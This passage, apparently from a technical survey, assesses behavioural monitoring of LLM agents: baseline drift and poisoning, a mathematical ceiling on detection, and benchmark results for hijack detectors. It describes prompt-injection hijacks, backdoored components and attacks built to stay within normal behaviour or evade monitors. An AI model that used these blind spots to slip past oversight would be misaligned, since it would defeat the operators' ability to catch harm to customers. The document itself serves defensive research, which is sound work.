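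Agents can also use different sequences of tool calls to reach the same result. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each of six language models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The tools were simulated and always gave the same output for the same input, so the differences between runs came from the models. He measured how similar two tool sequences were by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Turning "ticket, lookup, email" into "ticket, email" takes one deletion out of three steps, which gives a similarity of 0.67.

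The average similarity was 0.87, so the order of tools was fairly stable. Arguments were less consistent, with an average overlap of 0.69. A profile that flags every new argument would therefore raise many alarms. General properties, such as whether an email goes to a new outside address, would probably make better features than the exact text. Real agents are likely to vary more than these figures suggest, because their customers won't repeat identical requests as Yagubyan did.

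Unusual tool sequences were often a sign of an ordinary mistake. When a model used similar sequences each time it attempted a task, about 90% of its runs were correct, compared with 61% when the sequences varied more. An operator may want to know about those failures, so an alarm that is false for security purposes can still be useful. It still takes up an analyst's time, though, and many of the alarms a security team investigates will come from ordinary mistakes rather than attacks.

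Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences between runs happened in the first two steps, and he suggests that monitors could check only those steps. That may be sensible for reliability testing, but it would be a poor way to save money on security monitoring, because an agent can read a hostile instruction at any point in a session.

### When normal behaviour changes

A profile can also go out of date as soon as the agent's instructions or available tools change. Suppose the retailer adds an instruction for the support agent to check the customer record twice before sending an email. A normal session now has two lookups in a row, and its score rises from 0.08 to 0.85. With a threshold of 0.7, the roughly 7,000 sessions a day that follow the typical route would all set off alarms.

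Changing the model can also cause false alarms. In Yagubyan's tests, Llama 3.3 70B used an average of 3.3 different tool sequences per task, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 for the other five models. A profile learned from one of those five might flag many of Llama's normal sessions. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) presents a separate transition table for each of several models, although its purpose is to study how agents interact, not to detect attacks.

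Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that their method did not allow for changes in normal behaviour over time. AWS recommends updating baselines continually, with weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and windows of a month or longer for stable ones. A rolling baseline adapts to legitimate change, but it can also come to treat an attack as normal if the attack continues for long enough.

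Sharif proposes comparing the agent's behaviour with two profiles, one covering the last 24 hours and one covering 90 days. He would also require a signed record of every change to the agent's code, dependencies or model, and an abrupt shift in behaviour without such a record would set off an alarm. This usefully separates recorded changes from unexplained ones, but the signature proves only who approved the release. If a developer unknowingly includes a tampered component in an approved update, the change in behaviour will look legitimate.

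Six weeks after an approved change to the agent, more than half of the data in the 90-day profile would still come from the old version. The operator therefore needs to start a new profile at the recorded change, or at least stop using the old one to raise alarms.

### Narrow agents and separate profiles

These problems are smaller for agents with narrow jobs. In Yagubyan's tests, scheduling tasks had a sequence similarity of 0.91 and an argument overlap of 0.77. For deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the figures were 0.79 and 0.52. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep a detector's scope narrow. A scripted agent that reads an invoice, checks an order and records the result has few legitimate sequences of steps, so an unfamiliar one is more informative.

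For an agent this predictable, though, the operator may not need a learned profile. Forrest and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers formally specified what a program was allowed to do. For the invoice agent, this could be a short list of permitted sequences. Such rules need no training period, and an attack during data collection can't corrupt them. But someone has to write them, which becomes impractical as the number of legitimate routes grows. Learned profiles are probably most useful for agents that have a recognisable job but vary too much for a complete set of rules.

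Operators of agents that do several kinds of work can divide that work into roles. An assistant that handles both refunds and travel could have a profile for each, so that a refund in the middle of a travel booking stands out. Sharif also suggests comparing an agent with a group of similar agents, which could help with a new agent that has no history.

More profiles mean fewer sessions for each one. *Reproducible Social Structure* includes a starting state in its transition table only if the agents visited it at least 20 times. That is a reasonable minimum for describing behaviour but too low for treating an unseen transition as suspicious. A transition that normally happens 10% of the time has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 visits. The operator needs about 300 visits to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a transition that happens 1% of the time.

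The same shortage of data arises whenever the operator restarts the baseline after a change. The operator can reduce it by running the new version on test tasks before release, much as Forrest and colleagues did with artificial messages. Stored logs can supply realistic tasks, but the saved tool responses are useful only while the new version makes the same calls as the old one. Until enough live sessions accumulate, the retailer would have to rely more on fixed rules, such as holding any email that contains a customer record if the recipient's address doesn't match the one in the record.

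## Why a compromised agent can stay within its baseline

The retailer's transition table would miss the hijacked support session even with more data and a better threshold, because that session has the same sequence of tool calls as most harmless ones. A baseline can detect a compromise only if the compromise changes something the operator records. A short mathematical argument derives from this an upper bound on any detector's performance.

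### The ceiling on recall

The argument uses total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here, one distribution describes benign sessions and the other compromised sessions, using only the features in the log. Take any property a session can have, such as containing more than two customer lookups, and compare how common it is in each group. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any property, or combination of properties, can produce. It is 0 if the two groups look identical in the recorded features and 1 if they never overlap. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written coursework, gives the formal definition:

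TV(*P*, *Q*) = the largest value of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all events *A*

Setting off an alarm is also a property of a session. Its frequency among compromised sessions is the detector's recall, and its frequency among benign ones is the false-positive rate. The gap between them therefore can't exceed the distance:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) states this standard result for agent execution records. It applies to any detector whose alarm depends only on the recorded features, from a simple table to the best language model. If the distance is 0.10, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate catches at most 15% of compromised sessions. On a day when 10 of the retailer's 10,000 sessions are compromised, that means one or two real alarms among about 500 false ones.

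*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a related upper limit on the AUROC of any detector that tries to tell AI-written text from human writing. For agents, AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random compromised session above a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The limit is ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of compromised and benign sessions. If that distance were 0.10, for example, the limit would be about 0.6. The real distance depends on the agent, the attack and the log.

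A real baseline can also do much worse than the ceiling. Suppose that every compromised session took the support agent's most common route, as about 72% of benign sessions do. The distance would be 0.28, but a detector could reach the ceiling only by flagging every session on that route, which would catch every attack but also flag 72% of harmless sessions. A baseline that flags only unusual routes would catch none of the attacks.

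### Recording more about each session

Although the operator can't change the attack, they can change which features the logs record. For the support agent, a useful feature would be whether the recipient's address matches the one in the customer's record. Adding a feature never reduces the distance between normal and compromised behaviour, because a detector can always ignore it.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests software that looks for unauthorised agents on company computers. In one comparison, an agent and an ordinary program ran the same script with the same pattern of network connections, but contacted different remote services. Rules based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither, because they lacked the feature that distinguished the two. A detector that also checked which service each contacted flagged only the agent.

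Cao and colleagues measured how adding features affected the detection of accidental failures, not attacks. AI agents wrote programs for tasks such as playing an arcade game, along with checks to report when something went wrong. The team then changed the environment so that some programs failed. In the game Seaquest, the programs' own checks missed 52% of the failures. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics from the execution records reduced that share to 4%.

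The team also tested a general monitor that learned the normal range of many such statistics. It missed only 5% of the Seaquest failures, but it also raised alarms in 69% of the cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. A monitor can therefore be very sensitive to change but poor at recognising whether the change is harmful. In AppWorld, where programs compiled a daily report through a suite of application interfaces, the monitor missed 61% of the failures because the changes affected formats and identities that it did not record.

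More features also require more normal data. Inoue and Somayaji, in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (2006), compared several detectors for ordinary programs and found that false alarms seemed to increase with the number of distinct states a detector could record, though they concede that the published data made this hard to establish. They were responding to research on mimicry, in which an attacker makes an intrusion resemble normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto, in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), had shown that mimicry could defeat a working detector of this kind. Inoue and Somayaji argued that researchers had become too concerned with mimicry and had accepted more false alarms or narrower coverage to resist it. This trade-off is real, although Somayaji was not a neutral judge, because he had helped develop the system-call method that these attacks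 targeted.

### Pooling evidence over many sessions

The maximum possible detection accuracy is higher for a group of sessions than for one. A slight change that is undetectable in one session may become obvious over a thousand, much as a coin's slight bias does after enough tosses. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate, unless it starts at zero.

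Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, prove limits in both directions for tests of an AI system's outputs. The same reasoning applies to independent sessions. With *N* sessions, the gap between recall and the false-positive rate can't exceed *N* times the distance for one session. If that distance, ε, is above zero, some test can tell the two sources apart with an error rate of at most δ when

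*N* ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ)

For a distance of 0.10 and an error rate of 5%, this gives 738 sessions, which the retailer's agent completes in less than two hours. The upper limit implies that at least nine sessions are needed.

This calculation assumes that every session in the pool comes from the same compromised agent. That is realistic for a tampered model or tool, which can affect all of an agent's work, but not for one hijacked ticket. If only 0.1% of sessions are compromised, the pool's distance from normal falls from 0.10 to 0.0001. The formula then gives 738 million sessions, or about 200 years of the retailer's tickets. A better test might need far fewer, but a small seasonal change in customers' requests could easily hide a difference of 0.0001.

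The proof also shows only that a suitable test exists, not how to find it. Developers of AI-text detectors can generate as much AI text as they want and learn what distinguishes it from human writing. An agent's operator has plenty of normal sessions but no examples of a new attack, so may not know which property to count.

Keeping logs for longer therefore helps most against a compromise that persists. The operator needs to record identifiers for the tool version, memory items and requester in each session, so that analysts can pool sessions that may share a cause. Keeping the full text also lets analysts extract new features later. But if the recorded features are identical in benign and compromised sessions, analysts cannot use them to tell the two apart, however many sessions the operator keeps. In that case, recording more about each session helps more than keeping another year of the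 same logs.

Even a successful pooled test shows only that something is wrong with the group of sessions. By then the damage has already happened, and someone still has to find the sessions that caused it.

### Thirteen threats in a draft framework

Sharif's AEBA draft, the proposed monitoring framework with 24-hour and 90-day baselines, contains a detailed list of ways in which behavioural monitoring can fail. The August 2026 version names 13 threats, most of which fit into five classes:

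| Weakness | Threats in the draft | Main defences in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm through permitted actions | Stolen identity, misuse of a legitimate agent | Baselines, rules for known attack patterns |
| Gradual change | Slow shifts in behaviour, replaced components | Short and long baselines, signed records of changes |
| Contaminated baseline | Baseline poisoning | Long-term reference, comparison with similar agents |
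| Missing or forged events | Suppression, forgery, replay, false times | Signatures, sequence numbers, linked hashes |
| Several identities | Multiple fake agents, false group membership, abuse of delegation | Signed membership, limits on delegated permissions |

Sharif's draft is not a standard, and the IETF's rules allow others to cite it only as "work in progress". The August version expires on 27 February 2027. It contains no test results, so its defences are proposals.

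The evidence for the five weaknesses is uneven. The limit on detecting actions that look normal follows from a theorem. Researchers have proved and measured how attackers can contaminate certain older detectors. For agents, most claims about gradual change and multiple identities rest on argument or small simulations.

### Harm through permitted actions

Sharif acknowledges that AEBA can't detect behaviour that is "permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious". This follows from the bound when the distance is zero. He recommends checking an agent's components before deployment, but a harmless agent could still read a hostile ticket later. His only complete worked example is a burst of large, unusual payments, which is easy to detect with a baseline.

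Comparing an agent with others that do the same work can help if only one of them is compromised, but a tampered tool that they all share could shift the whole group's behaviour. Few businesses run many identical agents, and borrowing another company's baseline reveals information about that company's work, which is why Sharif recommends treating baselines as confidential.

A dormant change is even harder to detect before it activates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that a backdoor in a model's weights causes no anomaly until its trigger appears. Su and colleagues tested related tampering in an agent's instructions. Three tampered systems made the same decisions as the clean versions at least 96.6% of the time on ordinary tasks. But when tasks contained the trigger, 48% to 100% of outputs were harmful, depending on the model.

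Even when the trigger is unknown, a detector may flag the triggered action if it changes a recorded feature. The survey therefore goes too far in arguing that monitoring can't recognise the triggered behaviour unless the trigger is known. Still, nothing in the earlier sessions would have warned the operator.

### Gradual change and contaminated baselines

*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated what happens to a rolling baseline when an agent's use of tools gradually changes. The anomaly score peaked at 0.388 and fell to 0.270 by the end of the test as the baseline adapted. The paper predicts that the score would eventually approach zero and recommends a frozen reference instead. With a frozen reference, however, legitimate drift sets off more and more alarms until someone approves a new reference.

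Gradual change can also give an early warning. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) compared two monitors in 200 simulated episodes, half of which contained drift. One counted prohibited actions, while the other compared the whole mix of actions with the expected mix. The second warned earlier, which was possible because the simulation changed the mix of harmless actions first and added prohibited ones later. The simulation does not show how often real compromises develop in that order.

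Contamination is much better understood for an older kind of detector. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies detectors that represent normal data by its average and flag anything too far from it. It assumes that an attacker knows how the detector works and can add data but can't alter existing records. If the detector keeps all past data, the amount of data needed to shift the average grows exponentially with the size of the shift. If it keeps only a fixed number of recent examples, the amount grows only in proportion to the shift. Discarding old data helps the detector adapt to legitimate change but makes contamination much easier.

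Kloft and Laskov also proved that an attacker who controls only a limited share of the incoming data cannot shift the baseline beyond a certain point. For 20 known attacks on web servers, they calculated that the attacker would need to control about 5% to 15% of the traffic. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, contamination failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

These percentages don't apply to agents, whose sessions are very different from web requests. But an attacker's success probably still depends on their share of the traffic. One outsider would struggle to supply a tenth of the retailer's 10,000 daily tickets, but a single session is a tenth of the daily traffic for an agent that runs ten times a day. For agents with little traffic, a person may need to check each session before it enters the baseline.

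Kloft and Laskov's defence is to hold back new data, for example for 24 hours, and check whether a profile updated with it would flag too many normal requests. If so, the operator stops the updates. This requires a trusted set of normal examples, and the profile goes out of date while updates are off.

Signed records of legitimate changes make it easier to decide when a new baseline is justified. But this requires every prompt edit and tool update, including urgent fixes, to go through a controlled release. If developers bypass the process to save time, unexplained changes become normal and the records become much less useful.

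### Missing events and multiple identities

AEBA gives every event a sequence number and links it to the previous event by a hash, so deletions leave visible gaps. Signatures identify who produced each event, but the draft allows agents to sign their own events. The survey of agent threats points out that signing offers no protection when the signer is compromised.

The program around the agent, not the agent itself, should write and sign the log, using a key that the agent can't reach. Checking important actions against the mail server's records also helps, but it requires extra storage and engineering work, and ordinary faults will cause some of the mismatches. Sharif recommends rejecting events whose timestamps are more than 300 seconds off, which protects against an attacker resending old events. An outage can delay genuine events for longer than that, so the operator also needs a safe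 way to add them afterwards.

Profiling each agent separately can miss harm that several agents cause together, because each agent's share may look normal. AEBA requires a parent agent to sign the creation of any child agent and forbids the child wider permissions than its parent. It also raises an alarm when one keyholder creates many agents quickly. *From Admission to Invariants* similarly argues for recording who delegated work to whom, because without this record a detector can't recognise some changes in delegation.

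Operators can use these records to build profiles for a whole task or for everyone acting under one person's authority. But a combined profile covers more varied behaviour, so one agent's misuse may stand out less. Building one also requires consistent identities across systems and monitoring across sessions. According to the survey, current agent frameworks don't maintain baselines across sessions, so operators would have to do so themselves.

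### Defences that need no baseline

The retailer's rule holds any email that would send a customer record to an unfamiliar address, even if the session looks normal. But if 1% of the agent's 10,000 daily emails go to customers who have changed their address, staff must review about 100 legitimate emails a day.

*MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious tools, explains that such rules leave the agent vulnerable if they are too loose and stop useful tools from working properly if they are too strict. Inoue and Somayaji identified a related limit in detectors that derive permitted behaviour from a program's code. These detectors raise almost no false alarms, but they can't detect misuse that follows a legitimate path through the program. A list of permitted tool sequences has the same weakness, so rules for agents also need to cover recipients, amounts and types of data.

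Checking the hashes of an agent's components can reveal tampering without any behavioural evidence. Su and colleagues compared each component's hash with an approved list and detected all six kinds of tampering they tested. Evaluators that judged only the outputs accepted between 88.6% and 94.1% of tampered outputs on average. The hash check was bound to detect all six kinds, because each changed a component on the list.

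In further tests, rewording the agent's instructions without changing any of its decisions still caused a hash mismatch, which someone would have to review. When the team changed components that weren't on the list, the hashes still matched, even though between 33% and 78% of outputs changed. A complete list would fix this, but hashes still wouldn't catch a prompt injection in a customer's ticket, because it doesn't change any of the agent's approved components.

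Operators can also plant decoys that no legitimate task should use. *AgentShield* (2026) combines fake tools and fake credentials with lists of permitted values for tool arguments. In more than 6,800 test runs on four language models, it caught 90.7% to 100% of successful attacks on the commercial models. Across all attempts, including those that failed, it detected 25.8% to 36.5%.

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 normal tests with one model, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 0.79%. At that rate, the retailer would get 79 false alarms a day. Decoys also have to look plausible to a compromised agent without confusing a healthy one, and someone has to update them as the real tools change. An agent that misuses only its real tools never calls a decoy tool, so the retailer would still need the rule on outgoing email.

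## How well detectors trained on agent logs perform in tests

Detectors trained on agent logs are meant to catch many kinds of theft, including those that a rule on outgoing email would miss. Since late 2025, several research teams have tested them on recorded sessions. The best detectors find more than 90% of the attacks in their test sets, but most would give the retailer hundreds of false alarms a day. They tend to do worst on attacks that change only a small part of a session.

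Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with an F1 score, which combines recall with precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are real in the test set, so it is the positive predictive value at whatever prevalence the researchers chose:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A high F1 score can mean very little when many of the test sessions are attacks. A program that flags every session scores 0.67 if half of the sessions are attacks, and 0.93 if 86% are.

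### Learning tool order and conditions

*TraceAegis*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore and the financial technology company Ant Group, is close to a pure behavioural baseline because its detector learns only from normal sessions. It first gives each tool a level based on where the tool appears in those sessions. For example, one test agent, which directs patients to hospital departments, always fetches a list of symptom keywords, then asks for recommended departments, then fetches a checklist from each department. The keyword tool gets level 1 and the recommendation tool level 2. The department tools can come in any order, so they all get level 3.

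The software then splits each session into short units that follow the levels. For example, a session with a patient who has ankle pain and psychological discomfort produces one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry. Finally, a language model writes down the conditions under which each unit occurred and merges similar cases. If knee pain and arm pain both led to orthopaedics, the merged rule lists both symptoms.

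The software first checks a new session for units that were not in its training logs. If it finds none, a language model compares the session's details with the learned conditions. If the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry, the session could pass the first check but should fail the second.

The team recorded 1,300 normal sessions each from the clinic agent and an agent that files purchasing requests, and made 300 abnormal sessions for each agent. Half of the abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar sequence of tool calls, caused by an improper request or a malicious tool response. The others had a familiar sequence but a wrong match, such as the back-pain case. The best F1 scores were 0.965 on the clinic agent, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, and 0.936 on the purchasing agent, with GPT-OSS-120B.

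The published scores imply that half of the test sessions were abnormal. On the clinic agent, a recall of 0.963 means the detector found 289 of the 300 abnormal sessions, and a precision of 0.967 means it raised about 10 false alarms. The published accuracy of 0.965 matches a test with 300 normal sessions, (289 + 290) / 600. With all 1,300 normal sessions, accuracy would be 0.987. The false-positive rate was therefore about 3.3% on the clinic agent and, by the same calculation, 6.0% on the purchasing agent. With a smaller language model, Gemma 3 27B, the detector wrongly flagged about 36% of the clinic agent's normal sessions.

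Using rules learned from past sessions increased the number of purchasing sessions with a wrong match that GPT-OSS-120B found from 13 to 130 out of 150. The team also tested the system on the clinic agent with parts removed. Removing the levels reduced F1 from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B, and the latter score is worse than flagging everything. Removing the conditions reduced F1 less, to 0.908 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.892 with GPT-OSS-120B.

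That second result is odd because the detector still found about 275 of the 300 abnormal sessions without the conditions, so it must have caught at least 125 of the 150 whose sequence was supposed to look normal. The researchers do not explain this. Length may have helped the detector, since these sessions averaged 6.6 tool calls, compared with 4.7 for normal ones. Sessions involving a real attacker may not be noticeably longer.

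The team also tested the method at a technology company, on a working agent that looks for security flaws in software. The agent goes through five stages, from gathering background information to writing a report. Testers planted 140 anomalies in its sequence of steps. In one type, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had checked the running code. The detector found 132 of the 140. The team reports this as 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall, since all 140 cases were anomalies. The team doesn't report how many normal sessions the detector wrongly flagged, so the test doesn't show whether the company could have coped with the alarms.

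The hijacked support session would probably be harder to catch. Its sequence of ticket, lookup and email is familiar, so only the conditions could reveal the hijacking. The language model checking the conditions is told to accept one matching detail in each group and ignore unrelated extras. The ticket contains a genuine complaint about a parcel, so the session might pass despite the outside address. Stricter matching would make this less likely but would probably flag more harmless sessions.

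Contaminated training data would also be hard to correct. New sessions can add permitted relations between tools but can't remove old ones. If an attack gets into the training logs, its sequence stays permitted until the operator rebuilds the profile.

### Metadata against content

This method reads the text of tool arguments and responses, which many operators would prefer not to store. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much worse detection is without that text. The study covers agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its main data set, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions across 80 tasks, such as managing a calendar or searching the web. The attacks change what the agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns, or both.

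For each tool call, the metadata version of the detector used the tool's name, the length of the response and a number computed from the arguments. The content version used embeddings of the arguments and the response. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

On tasks that had not appeared in training, metadata gave an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Content raised it to between 0.89 and 0.975. The features mattered more than the detector's sophistication. Neural networks that treat a session as a graph of linked tool calls scored between 0.89 and 0.92, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.917. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, scored highest, at 0.975.

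The metadata figure is approximate because it varied widely across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.106. It may also slightly overstate how well metadata performs, since the number computed from the arguments and some of the links between calls depend on the text. The score is low mainly because attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change the text and not the choice of tools.

Detectors can do much better against other attacks. *AgentShield*, the decoy system, includes a second detector that uses 30 features of the agent's behaviour, such as how many tools it called and of what type. In a test, this detector found 99.1% of compromised sessions and raised no false alarms in 525 benign ones. It did almost as well on language models that were not in its training data, and on attacks in Kurdish and Arabic.

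The training labels probably explain much of this. They came from sessions in which the agent had called a decoy tool, so the detector was trained on attacks that had already led the agent into unusual tool use. Metadata can be enough to recognise such attacks.

### Shared tasks and other shortcuts

The results above come from a test in which no task appears in both the training and test data. When Zavrak split the sessions at random instead, the AUROC for metadata rose from 0.640 to 0.898. For content, it rose from 0.891 to 0.992 with the same type of neural network.

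The random split makes the test easier because different tasks use different tools. A detector can learn which tools go with the tasks that were usually under attack in the training data, then recognise those tasks in the test data. Real attackers don't follow the same pattern, so the extra points are weak evidence that the detector would catch them. *DriftNet* (2026), a prompt-injection detector, keeps its training and test tasks separate for the same reason.

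The retailer's support agent does the same kind of work every day, so tomorrow's tasks should resemble the training data. This is a good argument for a profile of normal behaviour, but it does not justify the higher score, because the retailer has no reason to expect attackers to favour the same tasks as a benchmark's designers did.

Separating tasks leaves other shortcuts in place. The normal sessions in RAS-Eval come from eight language models, but all the attacked ones come from a single model, glm-4-flash. A content detector could score well partly by recognising how that model writes. Zavrak acknowledges this but had too few normal sessions from glm-4-flash to rule it out.

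An experiment on failed sessions suggests that a detector's performance can depend heavily on which model simulates the customers. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested detectors on airline and retail agents that dealt with simulated customers. A detector based on text embeddings had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o wrote the customers' messages. When an open model wrote them, the AUROC fell to 0.547, barely above chance, although the agent's job was the same.

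### Attacks that change very little

Average recall can hide large differences between attacks. In one of Zavrak's test runs, a content detector found 87% of sessions where the attacker had changed both the tool's input and its output. It found 82% when only the output had changed, but 37% when only the input had. The 37% figure comes from only 57 sessions, so it is imprecise, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Changing one file path or document number barely alters the embedding of the arguments.

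About four fifths of the attacks in that test changed both input and output, which raised the overall recall. If real attackers more often change a single argument, the detector will miss a far larger share of attacks than it did in the test.

*AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions, shows a similar pattern. The paper tests a simple detector that looks for outside recipients and suspicious keywords. The detector found 88.0% of full hijacks, in which the agent serves the attacker from the injection onwards. It found only 8.2% of partial hijacks, in which one or two compromised steps sit among mostly normal ones, and 23.1% of attacks that hide a single delayed step between normal ones. The paper includes this detector to check that surface clues alone don't solve the benchmark, so a better detector may do well. Still, an attacker could exploit the weakness by letting the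 agent finish most of its normal work.

The same detector flagged 18.7% of sessions in which the agent had resisted the attack, nearly twice the rate for ordinary benign sessions. The logs of those sessions still contained the hostile text, including its keywords and addresses. Such an alarm doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong, though a security team may well want to know about the attempt.

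Performance also fell on ATBench, a more varied data set of 502 safe and 497 attacked sessions, where Zavrak's best AUROC was 0.784. ATBench has 2,084 different tools, compared with 34 in RAS-Eval. Its sessions are short, typically two or three tool calls, and some of its attacks are subtler. At its default threshold, the best detector found 61% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 21% of the safe sessions.

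### Errors are not attacks

Some cited studies on detecting abnormal agents include no attacks. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 31,742 anomalous sessions by taking correct sessions, changing one step in each, and having a language model continue from there in a way that fitted the error. In the resulting sessions, the agent reasons badly, calls the wrong tool, repeats itself, or carries on with a task that is impossible or already finished.

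They then trained a small language model to recognise the damage. Training raised its F1 score from 0.70 to 0.82, and the share of cases in which it correctly located and described the faulty step from 6% to 54%. When they left one whole field of work out of the training data, the F1 score on that field was still 0.83, which is better evidence of general skill than a score from a random split would be.

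But Liu and colleagues' detector recognises mistakes, and a hijacked agent may not make any. The hijacked support session, for example, is neither clumsy nor repetitive. Liu and colleagues also publish no false-positive rate, and half of their sessions are anomalous, so an operator can't tell how many alarms to expect even when using the detector only to catch mistakes.

Finding the faulty step would help an investigator, but scores on this task can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always named the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time in their failure data.

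Pathak, Kumar and colleagues also studied failures in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025). They used OpenTelemetry to record a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, and described each session with 16 features, such as its duration and number of steps. XGBoost, trained on labelled examples of normal and failed sessions, classified 98% of the stock-market sessions and 95% of the research sessions correctly. SVDD, which learned a boundary around normal sessions alone, classified 96% and 90% correctly.

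These results are less impressive than they look because the labels partly depend on the same information the detectors received. The team labelled a session as anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, and then gave the detectors counts of tools and steps. About half of the stock-market anomalies contained such repetition. Both methods missed the same 13 anomalies, and SVDD missed three more. The missed sessions were typically short and took the wrong route without loops or errors, as a stealthy attack might.

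SVDD is a real behavioural baseline, so its results are still useful. The published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 9 of 271 normal stock-market sessions (3%) and 12 of 49 normal research sessions (24%). A method that suits one agent can therefore be almost unusable for another.

A baseline may work better if it uses the model's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. In Naagarajan and Streif's main test, a detector trained on successful sessions reached an AUROC of 0.787 with activations, compared with 0.716 for simply counting steps. A language model asked to judge whether each session had succeeded did no better than chance and called 99% of them failures. But a business that rents its model from a provider usually can't see the activations.

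### A detector trained mostly on attacks

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model on 80,851 examples, including synthetic OpenTelemetry traces of agents stealing data or gradually gaining privileges. He estimates that about 90% of the examples focused on attacks. After training, the model correctly answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice security questions.

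The model did much worse on 30 traces that Del Rosario had labelled by hand, half of them malicious. It could label each trace benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 9 of the 15 malicious traces malicious, a recall of 60%, but also 10 of the 15 benign ones, a false-positive rate of 66.7%. It labelled the other 11 suspicious and none benign, so an operator who investigated every trace labelled suspicious or malicious would have to investigate all 30.

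Ordinary office work triggered some of the false alarms. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model labelled the activity as data theft. It also labelled a routine software release as an attempt to gain privileges. Del Rosario concludes that the model had learned to classify almost any multi-step sequence as a threat.

He tried to correct this with a new prompt, which explained that most business workflows are harmless and gave an example of each kind. The results did not change. He argues that this rules out prompting, but one prompt and 30 traces are not enough to show that. He proposes training on equal numbers of benign and malicious traces, which is sensible. Even then, he aims only for a false-positive rate below 35%, which would mean up to 3,500 false alarms a day for the retailer.

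### From test scores to daily alarms

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reviews eleven studies of detectors that read agent logs. In the test sets that mix normal and abnormal sessions, between 16.5% and 86.3% of the sessions are attacks or anomalies. None of the studies varies this share to measure how its detector performs when attacks are rare.

The table does this for the attack detectors discussed here. Recall and false-positive rates come from the studies, except for the clinic and purchasing false-positive rates, which are derived from the published scores. The last two columns are calculated with the formula for positive predictive value and do not appear in any of the studies.

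| Test and detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Alarms that are real at 1% prevalence | Alarms that are real at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic agent, learned rules with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3.3% | 23% | 2.8% |
| Purchasing agent, learned rules with GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 6.0% | 14% | 1.5% |
| RAS-Eval, XGBoost | 92.7% | 7.1% | 12% | 1.3% |
| RAS-Eval, random forest | 96.6% | 19.1% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
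| ATBench, random forest | 61.3% | 21.1% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Hand-labelled traces, language model trained mostly on attacks | 60.0% | 66.7% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Decoy-labelled sessions, 30 behavioural features | 99.1% | 0% in 525 sessions; could be 0.73% | 58% if the rate is 0.73% | 12% if the rate is 0.73% |

The two RAS-Eval rows show why the usual scores are a poor guide for choosing a detector. Random forest, another method based on decision trees, wrongly flags far more normal sessions than XGBoost. At 1% prevalence, the share of its alarms that were real would be less than half of XGBoost's. Yet its AUROC is almost the same (0.974 against 0.975) and its F1 score is higher (0.972 against 0.958), so an operator who compared only F1 scores would choose it. RAS-Eval contains so few normal sessions that false alarms hardly affect the F1 score.

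The model trained mostly on attacks has a false-positive rate higher than its recall, so a session it flags is slightly less likely to be compromised than one picked at random.

If 0.1% of the retailer's 10,000 daily sessions contained attacks, XGBoost used as a first filter would flag about 720 sessions a day, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read for roughly $115. XGBoost would miss about 7% of the attacks if they resembled those in RAS-Eval, and perhaps many more if they didn't.

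The published figures don't show how much recall would remain if an operator raised the alarm threshold until the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, for example. The test sets are also too small to measure such a low rate. A fifth of RAS-Eval's normal sessions is only about 120, and a detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% would have a 30% chance of raising no false alarms in that many sessions.

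### Alerts from a deployed system

Results from live use are much rarer. *ADR* (2026) describes a detection system that a business runs on its employees' AI agents. Two automated stages flag sessions for analysts to review. The analysts judged 34% of these alerts to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The remaining 17% were correct detections, but the activity was harmless and mostly carried out by the company's own security testers.

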